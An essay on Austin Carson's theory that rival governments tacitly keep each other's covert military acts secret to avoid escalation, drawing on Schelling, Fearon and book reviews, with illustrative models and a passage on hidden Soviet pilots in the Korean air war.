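# Tacit collusion between rivals: keeping each other's secrets to control escalation

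## What it means for rivals to keep each other's secrets

Tacit collusion in secrecy occurs when rivals, usually hostile governments, both know something and keep it from outside audiences without agreeing to do so. Each stays quiet because it expects publicity to hurt it. In a 2015 article, *Facing Off and Saving Face*, the political scientist Austin Carson worked out how the idea applies to war. He gave the fullest account in his 2018 book *Secret Wars*, which covers cases from the Spanish Civil War of the 1930s to the American occupation of Iraq. The best-documented case is the air war over Korea, where American and Soviet pilots fought each other for more than two years while both governments hid it.

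Governments have often discovered a rival's hidden act and said nothing, even though exposing it could embarrass the rival in front of allies and neutrals and put others on their guard. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that adversaries have strong incentives to mislead each other about their strength and resolve, and that the resulting errors help to cause wars. In an interview, E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), Carson drew the corollary that a state that finds out what its rival is hiding should, if anything, want to expose it, to reveal the rival's weaknesses and speed up countermeasures. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, a review of Carson's book, finds the discoverer's silence more puzzling than the rival's own secrecy. A state has obvious reasons to hide its own pilots, but it is much less obvious why the state they are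 shooting at would help.

### Escalation, limits and audiences

Carson argues that both governments fear large-scale escalation. Escalation is any increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict, and leaders often choose minor forms of it. Large-scale escalation means a war that has spread to a region or beyond, or one in which major powers fight each other directly, on a large scale and with public acknowledgement. John Schuessler quotes that definition from the book in H-Diplo | ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a set of reviews with a reply by Carson. Acknowledgement means that a government officially admits an act, whether or not others already know about it. Under this definition, two great powers whose pilots shoot at each other daily have not yet escalated on a large scale if their governments deny it. That makes the theory a little too easy to confirm, because silence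 keeps a war below the threshold partly by definition. The claim worth testing is that publicity would have caused a bigger war.

A war is limited when the powers involved hold back some of their capabilities and keep to recognised bounds, such as a border or a class of weapon. Shulsky's (2019) review of the book *Secret Wars* applies the term to conflicts where the outside great powers do not use their full range of capabilities. Fighting within the bounds can still be intense. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote of Korea that "within those limits, the war was 'all out'" (quoted in Isegoria, *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*).

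A covert act is one whose sponsor intends to stay hidden, or at least to be able to deny involvement, even if everyone can see the act. A town may watch an aircraft bomb a bridge without being able to prove who sent it. Dan Reiter, another of the H-Diplo | ISSF reviewers, points out that covertness comes in degrees. China sent a massive regular army into Korea and labelled the soldiers volunteers. Germany sponsored a moderate-sized force in the Spanish Civil War and made real efforts to conceal it. Spain let volunteers join the German army on the Eastern Front, with less open backing, and some Americans fought in the world wars before their country entered, without official sanction. Any definition that starts from "a covert act" therefore has unclear boundaries too.

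Carson considers domestic audiences the most important outside audiences. Hawks, in the elite or the public, press leaders to retaliate or expand a conflict, while doves press for restraint. Earlier scholars of secrecy mostly wrote about leaders who hide unpopular wars from doves, but Carson writes about leaders who hide provocations from hawks, both their own and the other side's. Exposure here means revealing a rival's hidden act to any audience beyond the two governments.

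### Schelling's limits and Goffman's backstage

Carson read Schelling and the sociologist Erving Goffman in graduate school, and told E-International Relations that all the research since then had built on their work.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked how enemies could settle on limits without negotiating. He tested this by having people play small games. In one, two players who could not communicate each wrote down a claim on $100, and they received their claims only if the two totaled no more than $100. Of 40 players, 36 wrote $50. In another, two commanders each had to send troops to a line on a map, knowing that mismatched lines meant a fight that neither wanted. Most players on both sides picked the river. Of the 56 possible pairings among those who picked something else, 55 failed.

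Schelling called such an answer a focal point, a solution that each side expects the other to expect. It has to be conspicuous and different in kind from the alternatives, but it does not have to be fair. He argued that "no gas" could hold as a limit in the Second World War because "some gas" would have raised many questions about how much, where and under what circumstances. The line between atomic weapons and all others worked in Korea for the same reason. The United States limited its help to the French in Indochina to equipment, which everyone could recognise as a limit, whereas a government that sends a few soldiers cannot easily convey how many more it will send. Schelling described such conflicts as mixed-motive games, in which the players are both opponents and partners, and one or both may prefer a limited defeat to being the first to break the rules.

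Once someone breaks such limits, Schelling wrote, "there is no assurance that any new ones can be found" in time to stop the conflict from widening. But if one side breaks a limit and only the other side notices, everyone else still thinks it holds. In *Facing Off and Saving Face*, Carson argued that adversaries who conceal foreign involvement in a war can exceed its limits without creating pressure to escalate further, which leaders would find hard to resist.

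Carson calls the place where this happens the "backstage", a word borrowed from Goffman, who described everyday social life as a kind of theatre. People perform roles on a frontstage that the audience can see, and keep whatever would spoil the performance backstage. Winter-Levy draws out the point relevant to war, which is that even rivals cover for one another because they want to preserve a stable definition of the encounter they are in. Similarly, a dinner guest who hears the hosts quarrelling in the kitchen might cover for them by talking a little louder about the weather.

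Carson made one large change to the theatre metaphor, which was to let the rival backstage. A restaurant keeps both customers and competitors out of its kitchen, but in Carson's version the competitor can walk in. The adversary is a "co-star", as he put it to E-International Relations, who sees the covert activity that domestic audiences usually cannot. Backstage here means activity that rivals can see and their publics cannot, and the show they put on together is limited war. The metaphor strains a bit because the rivals are also fighting each other. But it captures the possibility, missing from the ordinary picture of secrecy, that the enemy was always going to learn the secret and may be the only other party with a reason to keep it.

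### The conditions

For two rivals, A and B, tacit collusion in secrecy requires all of the following:

1. A does something in secret, or at least deniably.
2. B detects it and knows that A is responsible.
3. B could expose it and would gain something by doing so.
4. B refrains.
5. B refrains because it fears what publicity would set off, namely pressure on one government or both to widen or intensify the contest, at a cost to each.
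6. A and B have made no agreement to keep quiet.

Winter-Levy warns readers that Carson mostly uses "collusion" to mean tacit cooperation, though the word suggests a plot. Collusion in this sense does not require A to know that B has discovered its secret. B may keep quiet while A believes the secret is safe. B's restraint can still avoid provoking hawks, but A can't learn anything from it. Collusion also need not involve war. Carson suggested in the interview that two states breaking trade rules might both stay quiet to stop a dispute from growing, and that rebels and governments might do the same in a civil war.

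Suppose A's divers secretly mine a harbour belonging to an ally of B, and a freighter sinks. B's navy works out who did it. B's foreign minister could present the evidence to the United Nations and would very likely win a vote condemning A. The cabinet decides against it because it expects parliament to demand air strikes on A's naval base and doubts that it could refuse. This is tacit collusion in secrecy because B knows what A did, could expose it, and stays silent to avoid escalation, all without speaking to A. If any of these conditions were missing, it would not be tacit collusion.

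Suppose state A secretly lays mines that sink a freighter, and state B says nothing. B is keeping A's secret only if it knows what A did, the act is not already public, and B gives something up by staying silent. If A had announced a blockade and laid the mines in daylight, B's silence would be restraint, but there would be no secret to keep. If B's navy had blamed an old mine from an earlier war, B would be silent out of ignorance. If the navy had correctly identified A, but the freighter belonged to a smuggler nobody would miss and the world already thought A capable of much worse, B would gain nothing from exposure and its silence would be indifference. Similarly, B would give up little by staying silent if its only evidence were a diver's hunch that no one would believe.

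If B's minister gives the photographs to a friendly newspaper and denies it, B has still exposed the secret. If the two intelligence chiefs meet at a funeral and promise not to mention each other's mines, they have made an explicit secret deal. Such a deal may serve the same purpose as tacit collusion, and may even grow out of it, but the parties can negotiate its terms and accuse each other of breaking them, whereas tacit colluders have only each other's conduct to guide them.

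The case is harder to classify if B has mines of its own in A's waters and keeps quiet because it expects A to expose them in retaliation. It meets the fifth condition if B thinks that two revelations in one week would leave both governments facing crowds who want a war. If B fears only embarrassment, the case does not meet that condition, and "mutual blackmail" describes it better.

### Other reasons for saying nothing

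The fifth condition is the hard one because it concerns motive, and governments have many motives for secrecy. Carson contrasted the escalation account with two older explanations. One is operational security, in which states hide things from their enemies to gain an advantage over them. Schuessler reports that Carson's example is China's secrecy as it entered the Korean War. Shulsky adds that a state may keep a small first intervention covert to put its adversary off guard before a larger one. These motives explain much secrecy but hardly any collusion, because the reason for hiding an act from an enemy disappears once the enemy finds out. If A knows that B has caught it and still denies the act to the world, A must have another audience in mind.

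The other explanation is that leaders hide unpopular wars from their own doves. Carson's example is the secrecy that eased the United States into Vietnam. This explanation was developed to account for why A hides, but Shulsky points out that it can also account for B's silence. A government may keep quiet about enemy action because the news would frighten its own public or third parties and increase opposition to its part in the conflict. This motive is the easiest to mistake for fear of escalation because both involve talk of a wider war. The leaders Carson describes fear the wider war itself, whereas leaders evading doves fear that voters will be frightened by it and want to get out.

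Shulsky also thinks that Carson underrates weakness as a reason for silence. A government that complains loudly about an intervention and then does little about it shows that it can do little. The two explanations are closer than they look, because exposure forces B's leaders to choose between retaliating and looking weak. Carson stresses the danger that they will retaliate, while Shulsky stresses the damage if they don't. Many leaders who fear publicity probably fear having to make that choice.

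B may also keep A's secret to protect its intelligence sources. If B learned about the mines by reading A's coded telegrams, it will lose access to the telegrams soon after a minister quotes them in public. B would have this reason to stay silent even if it did not fear a wider war, or was planning one.

These motives differ from collusion in who else would suffer from publicity. When B is protecting a source, A would be glad to learn of the leak. When B is hiding its weakness, or keeping bad news from its doves, A could benefit from B's humiliation or the collapse of B's war effort. Fear of escalation is different because a wider conflict would hurt both sides. A may have its own selfish reasons for wanting the act to stay hidden, but B's silence serves a shared interest only if both would suffer from escalation.

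Governments often have several of these motives at once. Carson's book includes a disclaimer, quoted by Shulsky, that the theory is no "master cause" of all secrecy in war. In the H-Diplo | ISSF exchange, Carson compared secrecy to a Swiss army knife. A leader may conceal civilian deaths from a drone strike one day to avoid criticism from doves, and conceal a regional power's sponsorship of a militia the next to avoid calls for retaliation from hawks. Carson also left outside the theory some well-known secret operations in which there was no rival great power to provoke. He told E-International Relations that American special forces raids into Pakistan and drone strikes in Yemen were secret for operational reasons or because of politics in the host country.

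### Finding the motive behind a silence

The best evidence of why B never mentioned the mines would be what its officials wrote to one another at the time, such as a memo recording that disclosing the mines would lead to demands for air strikes that the cabinet could not resist. Memoirs are less reliable, because any retired minister has reason to say they were trying to prevent a wider war.

Conduct helps as well. The motives imply different endings to the silence, and each of them has trouble with different facts.

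| B's reason for silence | When B should start to talk | What would count against this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of escalation | When the danger of a wider war recedes, or B comes to want one | B is just as quiet about acts that nobody would retaliate for |
| Protecting a source | When B gets evidence it can show without giving the source away | B stays silent with one of A's mines sitting in its dockyard |
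| Evading doves | When B's public is firmly behind the war | B stays silent while its public is clamouring to fight harder |
| Hiding weakness | When B has a strong reply ready | B stays silent although it could easily answer in kind |
| Indifference | When the act begins to cost B something | Ministers argue over the decision, or lean on editors to drop the story |

None of these is decisive alone. A recovered mine, for instance, rules out the telegram explanation for B's silence, but B may still have kept quiet because it was weak or its public was dovish. And since motives mix, showing that officials worried about escalation does not show that B would have spoken up without that worry, had everything else stayed the same. The best case history is likely to offer is probably one in which B had evidence it could show, a hawkish public and the means to retaliate, but its officials still wrote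 that publicity was too dangerous.

Jessica Weeks, who also reviewed the book for H-Diplo | ISSF, raised a problem that a single well-documented case cannot resolve. Leaders choose much of the escalation risk they run. If some trait makes leaders both take risks and act secretly, danger and secrecy will appear together even if the danger does not cause the secrecy. Weeks suggests that this trait is dictatorship, since many scholars think dictators face milder political consequences for wars and can hide them more easily. Carson replied that the risk also depends on what opponents and third parties do, and that the practice occurs under different types of regime. Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman all intervened covertly, and both Nazi Germany and the United States kept quiet about interventions they had detected.

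The reply deals well enough with dictatorship, but it is weaker against the general worry, because some other trait could play the same part. That worry applies more to A's decision to hide than to B's decision to keep silent, since A chose to mine the harbour and B is responding to a danger largely of A's making. A second point in Weeks's review is a bigger problem for explaining B's silence. Carson argues that leaders are more willing to collude when nobody else is exposing the act. An explanation of B's silence must therefore also explain why every other government that knew stayed silent, and Weeks finds no such explanation in the book.

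The records are lopsided. Reiter notes that a state that wanted secrecy during a war often wants it afterwards, and hides or destroys the papers. The gaps are probably worst for recent interventions, small ones, and those by authoritarian governments. He cites a similar problem in research on terrorism, where one quantitative study found that scholars may underestimate how much democracy reduces attacks, because authoritarian states are better at concealing attacks on their own soil. Research on collusion could be distorted in the same way. Historians can find out why Washington kept quiet far more easily than why Moscow did, so they could mistake a habit of American officials for something states do in general.

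## Why silence might keep a conflict small

A government that keeps a rival's secret out of fear must believe that publicity would start something it could not easily stop. Carson's case for that belief comes down to five steps:

1. Both governments would be worse off in a large-scale war than in the conflict they already have.
2. Neither government fully controls whether the conflict grows into one.
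3. Publicity about a hidden act strengthens hawks in both countries, who press their leaders to retaliate.
4. Publicity also suggests to the rival that the exposer cares little about keeping the war limited, while silence suggests restraint.
5. Exposing the act therefore makes a large-scale war more likely, and a government that dreads such a war may do better to stay silent, even though it gives up a propaganda victory.

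The argument assumes both that leaders can't fully control escalation and that neither government wants a wider war. If leaders had full control, exposure would cause nothing worse than embarrassment, and a government that wanted a wider war would have no reason to keep quiet. Carson argued in the introduction to *Secret Wars* that since the First World War, large-scale escalation has become unacceptably damaging and leaders have lost some of their control over whether it happens.

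### How publicity arms the hawks

In the mined harbour example, state B's navy has worked out that state A sank a freighter. Suppose this time that B's minister publishes the photographs, and parliament demands air strikes on A's naval base. B's leaders would have preferred to sweep the harbour and say nothing, so they bomb a fuel depot, the mildest response they can get parliament to accept. People in A had never heard about the mines, so they see an unprovoked attack. A's leaders can now admit to the mines, put up with the bombing, or hit back. The conflict is already two steps bigger, even though each government has done only the minimum its own hawks would accept.

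Publicity also makes the conflict harder to stop. Shulsky points out that once a public wants to win by whatever means necessary, its leaders lose face by accepting a disadvantageous settlement, and secrecy preserves their room to manoeuvre.

One argument for silence assumes that the public would push leaders to escalate. Schuessler, in the H-Diplo roundtable, notes that several lines of research indicate it often does, including work on nationalism, on the surge of support that leaders enjoy in a crisis, and on the penalty they face at home for backing down. But he also notes a long liberal tradition that holds that publics are more peaceful than their leaders, and he wonders whether the realists George Kennan and Hans Morgenthau were right that the public is too dovish in peacetime and too hawkish in war. Carson liked the suggestion, and replied that the theory covers only conflicts already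 under way, and that leaders may have most to fear from looking restrained early on, before the limits have settled. That seems reasonable, but it makes the premise depend on the public's mood at the time, and the leaders of a war-weary country would need another reason for silence.

Survey experiments give the premise some support. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, argued that support for retaliation depends more on how covert an attack is than on its type or the damage it does. They looked at when the target finds out about an attack and how certain it is of who was responsible. A government that has caught its rival can influence both by choosing what to publish and when.

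Deniability had mixed effects in a later experiment. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, asked cadets at the US Military Academy how to respond to various attacks, some of which were deniable because the attacker used cyber operations or a proxy group. The cadets were more likely to want to escalate after a deniable attack, but they preferred milder responses. Sukin and Hedgecock explain that deniable attacks sit on the low rungs of an escalation ladder, where climbing one more rung has small consequences, so people climb more readily but end up lower than they would after an open attack.

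Carson's theory concerns large-scale war, so how far a conflict escalates matters most, and the milder responses count in the theory's favour. The greater willingness to escalate counts against it, because each escalation could start a chain of retaliation. However, the cadets all knew about the attack, so the experiment is more relevant to A's choice of a deniable method than to B's choice not to tell the public.

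### What silence tells a rival

Carson's other mechanism applies when the two governments are unsure of each other's intentions, whereas hawks could cause trouble even if the governments understood each other perfectly. If A has mined a harbour, it has to guess whether B will treat the mines as a nuisance or as the start of a bigger war, and B's reaction helps it judge. Carson told E-International Relations that a state that exposes a breach of well-known limits signals that it doesn't care much about them. A state that stays quiet shows that it wants everyone to keep seeing the war as limited.

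Governments often try to reassure each other, and rivals usually discount what they say. Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He began by asking why states fight at all, since fighting destroys things both sides value and there should almost always be a settlement that both would prefer. Suppose two states dispute $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, war is worth $30 to each, and any split that gives each side more than that beats fighting. But if each is certain it would win, war looks worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

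Rival states could correct their misjudgments of each other by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that each has reasons to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its willingness to fight in order to get a better deal, or conceal its strength so that it can strike first. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would have had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. In July 1914 Russia did warn Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

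In Fearon's model, statements that a state can make without penalty carry no information, because it would say whatever got it the best deal. A signal is informative only if sending it has a penalty that might deter a state of the other type.

Covert action and silence both have drawbacks. According to Shulsky, an intervener that acts covertly may have to send a smaller force with fewer kinds of weapon, supply it less efficiently, and forgo the credit for standing by an ally. Carson, quoted by Winter-Levy, calls the result a "blend of moderate resolve and moderate restraint". The intervener cares enough to fight, but also cares enough about limiting the conflict to hide its role. A state that detects the intervention and stays silent gives up a diplomatic or propaganda advantage, but avoids publicly committing itself to defeating the intervention.

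Those costs only partly satisfy Fearon's condition. A state that doesn't mind a wider war will usually expose its rival for the propaganda value, but it might keep quiet to protect a source or catch the rival off guard. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to want a limited war or to be preparing a wider one. Suppose also that B would stay silent nine times in ten if it wanted a limited war, and three times in ten if it were preparing a wider one. If B stays silent, A should raise its estimate that B wants a limited war from 50 to 75 percent. If B exposes the mines, A should lower that estimate to about 13 percent. With these invented numbers, exposure should alarm A more than silence reassures it.

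Carson presented the theory as a correction to Fearon. He told E-International Relations that Fearon's perspective overlooks how the destructiveness of modern war can lead adversaries to share an interest in limiting it, and how revealing information makes that harder. The first criticism is a little unfair, because Fearon's puzzle starts from the fact that war harms both sides. The second is more important, but it uses "information" in a different sense. Fearon is concerned with what rivals don't know about each other. In Carson's theory the rivals already know, as A knows about its own mines before B publishes its photographs, and the danger comes from other people finding out.

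Fearon's and Carson's accounts differ on what publicity is good for. For Fearon, one way leaders can make a threat believable is to ensure that they will suffer politically at home if they don't carry it out. Carson's leaders try to avoid that pressure, since a leader who can't back down also can't keep the war small. Fearon saw this problem too, and wrote that costly signals may even increase the risk of war. A government that goes public shows resolve but loses some control, so it can stay silent to show restraint if it is willing to give up a propaganda victory. Fighting in secret may also reduce some of the ignorance that worried Fearon, because each side learns how good the other's forces are.

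### The price of silence: an illustration

Fear of escalation is only one of the things B's cabinet has to weigh. The following inequality is an illustration with invented numbers, and not Carson's own model. B does better to stay silent if

(1 − λ)(p1 − p0)L > g + s + λk

where:

- p0 is the chance of large-scale escalation if the act stays secret
- p1 is the chance of it if the act becomes public
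- L is what large-scale escalation would cost B
- g is what B gains by exposing A
- s is the harm B suffers by leaving A's act unhindered
- λ is the chance that the secret leaks anyway
- k is the cost to B if a leak shows that it hid what it knew.

If B exposes A, its expected loss is p1L − g. If B stays silent, it suffers s whether or not the secret holds. With probability 1 − λ the secret holds, and B also faces the lower danger p0L. With probability λ the secret gets out, and B also faces the full danger p1L, plus k for the cover-up. Comparing the expected losses from exposure and silence gives the inequality.

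Suppose publicity would raise the chance of a large war from 2 to 10 percent, so that p0 = 0.02 and p1 = 0.10. Let L = 100, g = 2, s = 0 and k = 5. If B were sure that nobody else would talk, its expected loss would be 8 from exposure and 2 from silence. The expected loss from silence rises as a leak becomes more likely, and it matches the loss from exposure when λ reaches about 0.46. If the mines also do B some damage while it stays silent, so that s = 3, this threshold falls to about 0.23.

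The increase in risk from publicity, p1 − p0, matters more than the size of L. If publicity raised the risk only from 2 to 4 percent, the expected harm from it would be 2, the same as the gain from exposing A, so silence would have no advantage, even though the war would be just as terrible. Publicity may also add little to the risk because the conflict is already so dangerous. Evidence that officials dreaded a wider war is therefore not enough to explain their silence, because they also had to believe that publicity would make one more likely.

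The inequality treats s as fixed, although A may mine more harbours once it learns that B won't complain. It also treats every act as either secret or public, so it can't address Reiter's question of why a denial should matter when everyone knows the truth.

### Why a cartel needs threats and silent rivals may not

Now suppose that each state has caught the other, because B has mines in A's waters too. Each decides once, without knowing what the other will do, whether to expose its rival. Either revelation makes the whole contest public. With the same numbers as before, and s = 0, the expected costs are:

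| | B stays silent | B exposes A |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A loses 2, B loses 2 | A loses 15, B loses 8 |
| **A exposes B** | A loses 8, B loses 15 | A loses 8, B loses 8 |

If B expects A to stay silent, B loses 2 by staying silent and 8 by talking, so it stays silent. The same is true for A. Neither has to promise anything, trust the other's good nature, or expect to meet it again. But if B expects A to talk, B should talk too, and lose 8 instead of 15. Either outcome holds once both states expect it. Silence is better for B as long as it thinks the chance that A will talk is below about 46 percent. This is the earlier limit on λ, with A as the source of the leak.

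Firms that fix prices are in a worse position. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) considered two firms that sell the same product and have the same costs. If both charge a high price, they share the profit equally. A firm that undercuts the other by a tiny amount takes the whole market and nearly doubles its profit. In a single round, each firm would therefore undercut the other, even if it understood that both would be better off if neither did.

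Repeated competition can help two firms sustain a high price. Suppose both expect any undercutting to start a price war that permanently eliminates profits. Let π be their total profit per period at the high price, and let the discount factor δ be the value a firm places today on a euro received next period. A firm that keeps to the high price earns π/2 every period, worth (π/2)(1 + δ + δ² + …), while a firm that cheats earns π once and then nothing. Keeping to the high price is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/2. With three firms, each gets a smaller share and has more to gain by cheating, so δ must be at least about 0.67. Ivaldi and colleagues add that the punishment must be severe enough to deter cheating, and that firms must find it in their interest to carry it out.

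When someone breaks the silence, escalation follows because hawks demand it and because the rival draws the wrong conclusion, and both governments would stop it if they could. The threat of escalation is credible because no government has to decide to punish the breach, whereas a cartel's main difficulty is making its threat of punishment credible. However, firms can sometimes repair a breach by raising their prices again after a price war, while silent rivals can't make a published photograph secret again.

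Both arrangements are harder to sustain with more participants. A bigger cartel has less profit to share out, and a secret known to more governments is more likely to leak, since any one of them can reveal it. If each of several other governments had a 10 percent chance of talking, independently of the rest, B would still do better to stay silent when five of them knew (a 41 percent chance of a leak) but not when six did (47 percent). A government that sees others wavering has more reason to speak, which gives the others more reason to speak too. This is one way to understand Weeks's complaint that Carson explains each state's silence by the silence of others.

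One comparison in the introduction to *Secret Wars* fits secret-keeping in war better than Carson's comparison with price-fixing firms. A firm discovers that a competitor is evading tax through offshore accounts. It could report the competitor, but regulators might then look harder at the whole industry, so it stays quiet without the competitor having to threaten it.

Economists have begun to question whether high prices always depend on threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) disputes the standard view that, without rewards and punishments, prices stay above the competitive level only if somebody fails to optimise. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), firms whose software learns to set prices by trial and error can get stuck at high prices permanently, without any punishment. Software can apparently reach collusion that two calculating firms could not sustain in a single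 round. The calculating firms that Ivaldi and colleagues describe still need the threat of punishment to collude.

### If everyone dreads escalation, who would escalate?

Schuessler finds a central tension in the theory. Carson describes large-scale escalation as "universally counterproductive and difficult to control". If every major power knows that a big war would be a disaster, why would hawks have so much influence, and why would rivals find it so hard to tell each other that they don't want one?

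Carson replied by distinguishing inadvertent from intended escalation. Leaders may never choose a large war, yet take retaliatory steps that set off a cycle that leads to one. This answers the charge of contradiction well. In the story of the fuel depot, nobody wanted anything larger than the step they were taking. Hawks don't have to want a world war either. They can believe that one air strike will settle the matter, or care less than the leaders do about where it might lead, a possibility Carson allows for in the reply to Weeks. But then the theory depends on people at home misjudging or discounting the danger, and on leaders being unable to explain it to them. That may well be common, but it is an assumption about politics that does not follow from the destructiveness of modern war.

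Schuessler also suspects that moderate stakes explain much of why the conflicts Carson studied stayed limited. The major powers cared enough about them to intervene but could tolerate losing. When the stakes are high enough, a government may prefer even large-scale escalation to losing. Schuessler concludes that the dynamics of secret war would not apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Reiter's review gives this some support from the intervener's side. The Soviet Union could keep its role in Vietnam small and hidden because North Vietnam was holding its own. In October 1950 China needed a force far too large to hide, because UN forces had overrun North Korea and American troops were threatening its border.

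Carson's reply did not address the stakes, and Schuessler is largely right about them. The inequality represents the stakes as s, the harm B suffers by leaving A's act alone. With the original numbers, silence is not worthwhile at any leak risk once s reaches 6. But high stakes may also make the public angrier, and so make publicity more dangerous. If p1 rose from 0.10 to 0.22 while s rose to 10, silence would still be worthwhile up to a leak risk of about 0.32. Whether rivals would keep each other's secrets in a war over Taiwan therefore depends on whether the danger of publicity or the harm from inaction grows faster, and Schuessler's flat exclusion seems too strong.

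Carson can limit the theory to conflicts with moderate stakes, since it already covers only local conflicts that have not yet escalated to a large scale. But Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, complains that Carson's criteria are so narrow that they leave little room to rebut the argument. If the theory excludes every war in which a government preferred escalation to defeat, no such war can count against it. To avoid this, researchers would have to judge the stakes from what leaders said before they chose between silence and exposure, without considering how the war turned out.

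### Leaders who want to stay in office

Carson's leaders judge secrecy by its effect on national and international security. Weeks replies that a large literature portrays leaders as caring most about their own political survival. A leader who hides an intervention from a hawkish public has to pretend that the country is staying out of a conflict voters want it to join. Opponents will accuse the leader of negligence. If the truth comes out, voters may feel that the leader has subverted checks and balances, even if they would have supported the intervention. Weeks thinks this may be why the book has few covert interventions by democracies. The only significant standalone case was American aid in Afghanistan from 1980, when the American public had little appetite for war and was unlikely to pressure leaders into it.

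Carson conceded that leaders' incentives are more complex than the theory allows, but thought that taking one's country into a large-scale war is very often incompatible with staying in power. Leaders trying to stay in office may make threats or escalate a little and still avoid such a war. This argument is convincing about choosing a large war, but less so about risking one. A prime minister who expects to lose an election next month unless the government looks tough may accept an extra 8 percent chance of disaster, particularly if a successor would have to deal with it. If such a leader feels only half of the country's loss from the war, L in the original example falls from 100 to 50, and silence is the better choice only while the risk of a leak is below about 0.22. Keeping L at 100 but making the scandal of a cover-up four times as damaging has much the same effect.

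Carson accepted that covert intervention can make leaders look weak by creating a mistaken impression of inaction, and offered some remedies. Leaders can pair a restrained public role with a riskier hidden one, as Lyndon Johnson did by combining open operations in Vietnam with covert ones in Laos. A closed-door briefing to legislators, or press coverage of a covert programme, can reassure hawks that something is being done.

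These remedies help A more than B. They show hawks that their own government has been active, whereas B is concealing something its rival did. If B's ministers brief hawkish legislators about A's mines, they give those legislators a grievance. A better defence for B, which Carson didn't use, is that voters who have never heard of the mines can't blame the government for ignoring them, so B looks weak mainly if the secret leaks. This defence fails when the damage is visible. If voters have watched a freighter burn in the harbour, they will ask who did it, and a government that claims not to know may look incompetent as well as weak.

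Carson's last reply was that domestic politics is only part of the explanation. Rivals can see each other managing the appearance of a conflict and can take this as a sign of restraint, whatever the public mood at home. He pointed to then-recent episodes between Iran and the United States, in which covert reactions to provocations could suggest a wish to de-escalate, while open ones seemed to invite a wider conflict.

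Because exposure can also cause misunderstanding, the theory doesn't depend entirely on hawks. How well it holds without them depends on how much of the danger comes from misunderstanding. Suppose that, of the 8 percentage points that publicity adds to the risk of war in the example, 5 come from hawks and 3 from the message that exposure sends to A. Without the hawks, B would still do better to stay silent, but only while the chance of a leak was below one in eight. A government with a calm public therefore has a reason to keep its rival's secret, but only if few other people know it.

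## The air war over Korea, 1950 to 1953

The air war began because a Chinese army needed protection from American bombers. North Korea, which the Soviet Union had armed, invaded South Korea in June 1950. The United States led a United Nations force to defend the South, and by October that force was advancing through North Korea towards the Yalu River, the border with China. Mao Zedong, China's leader, decided to send troops across the river. China had no air force to protect the bridges those troops depended on, as the historian Kathryn Weathersby points out in an interview in American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III*, and only the Soviet Union could provide one.

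Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, was reluctant to join the air war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991), he had promised Mao that the Soviet Union would handle it, but had changed his mind by 10 October because he feared American strategic bombers and giving Washington a pretext for a nuclear attack. He also ordered Soviet advisers to leave North Korean divisions in case the enemy captured them. But the Chinese still needed air cover, so Stalin sent regiments of the new MiG-15 jet fighter, whose pilots were in combat by November.

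### A disguise the enemy could see through

The Soviet pilots flew from Chinese bases just north of the Yalu, which the UN command had put off limits to its own aircraft. They defended the river bridges, the airfields and a hydroelectric station, mostly in a corner of North Korea that Americans called MiG Alley.

Accounts of the Soviet pilots' disguise differ. The Washington Times (2003), reviewing a history by Xiaoming Zhang that draws on Soviet and Chinese files, reports that the aircraft had North Korean markings and the pilots had Chinese uniforms and pseudonyms. If captured, pilots were to say they were Chinese of Soviet extraction. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the pilots wore North Korean uniforms and were supposed to speak Korean on the radio. Few if any of them knew the language, so they carried a card with common messages spelled in Russian letters. They could not keep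 speaking Korean in a dogfight, and American pilots soon heard Russian over the radio. In the later years of the war, Soviet MiGs often flew with Soviet markings.

Moscow was stricter about where its pilots could fly. At first they could go only as far as the Yalu and the coast, and later up to 75 kilometres into North Korea. *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement* (Lineer, 1993), an American officer's thesis that uses Soviet veterans' accounts, puts the later limit at a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan. Soviet pilots were not allowed to chase an enemy south of that line, and the Americans took advantage of this. Moscow also banned flights over the sea and over territory held by UN forces. In May 1951 Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh ejected, landed in UN-held territory and killed himself to avoid capture. Zhang found that UN forces never captured a Soviet pilot.

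The flight limits therefore denied Washington a prisoner to show the world, even though American pilots knew who they were fighting. It is less clear whether Stalin expected from the start that the Americans would find out. Winter-Levy writes that he had good reason to assume the United States would detect the pilots, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he probably hoped to keep them secret. If the magazine is right, the disguise began as ordinary concealment from an enemy. By the time the Soviet markings appeared, Moscow can't have cared much about hiding the pilots' nationality from the Americans in the air.

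### The size of the hidden war

Estimates of how many Soviet personnel took part over the whole war range from about 40,000 to a little over 70,000. The history site Korean War Educator gives 72,000, of whom 5,000 were pilots. Most of the others manned anti-aircraft guns, searchlights and radar. Wartime figures are much lower, partly because they count only the people present at one time, and Moscow replaced whole divisions at once. At least twelve air divisions served in turn.

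| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000, falling to 10,000 | Soviet troops inside North Korea in summer 1951 and in May 1953 | American government estimates in Lineer |
| 26,000 | The Soviet air corps from 1952, including its ground units | General Georgi Lobov, who had commanded it, in Lineer |
| Up to 30,000 | Russians "physically involved" in the war | CIA reporting in Winter-Levy |
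| About 70,000 | Air defence troops who served along the Yalu during the war | Soviet accounts in Air & Space Forces Magazine |

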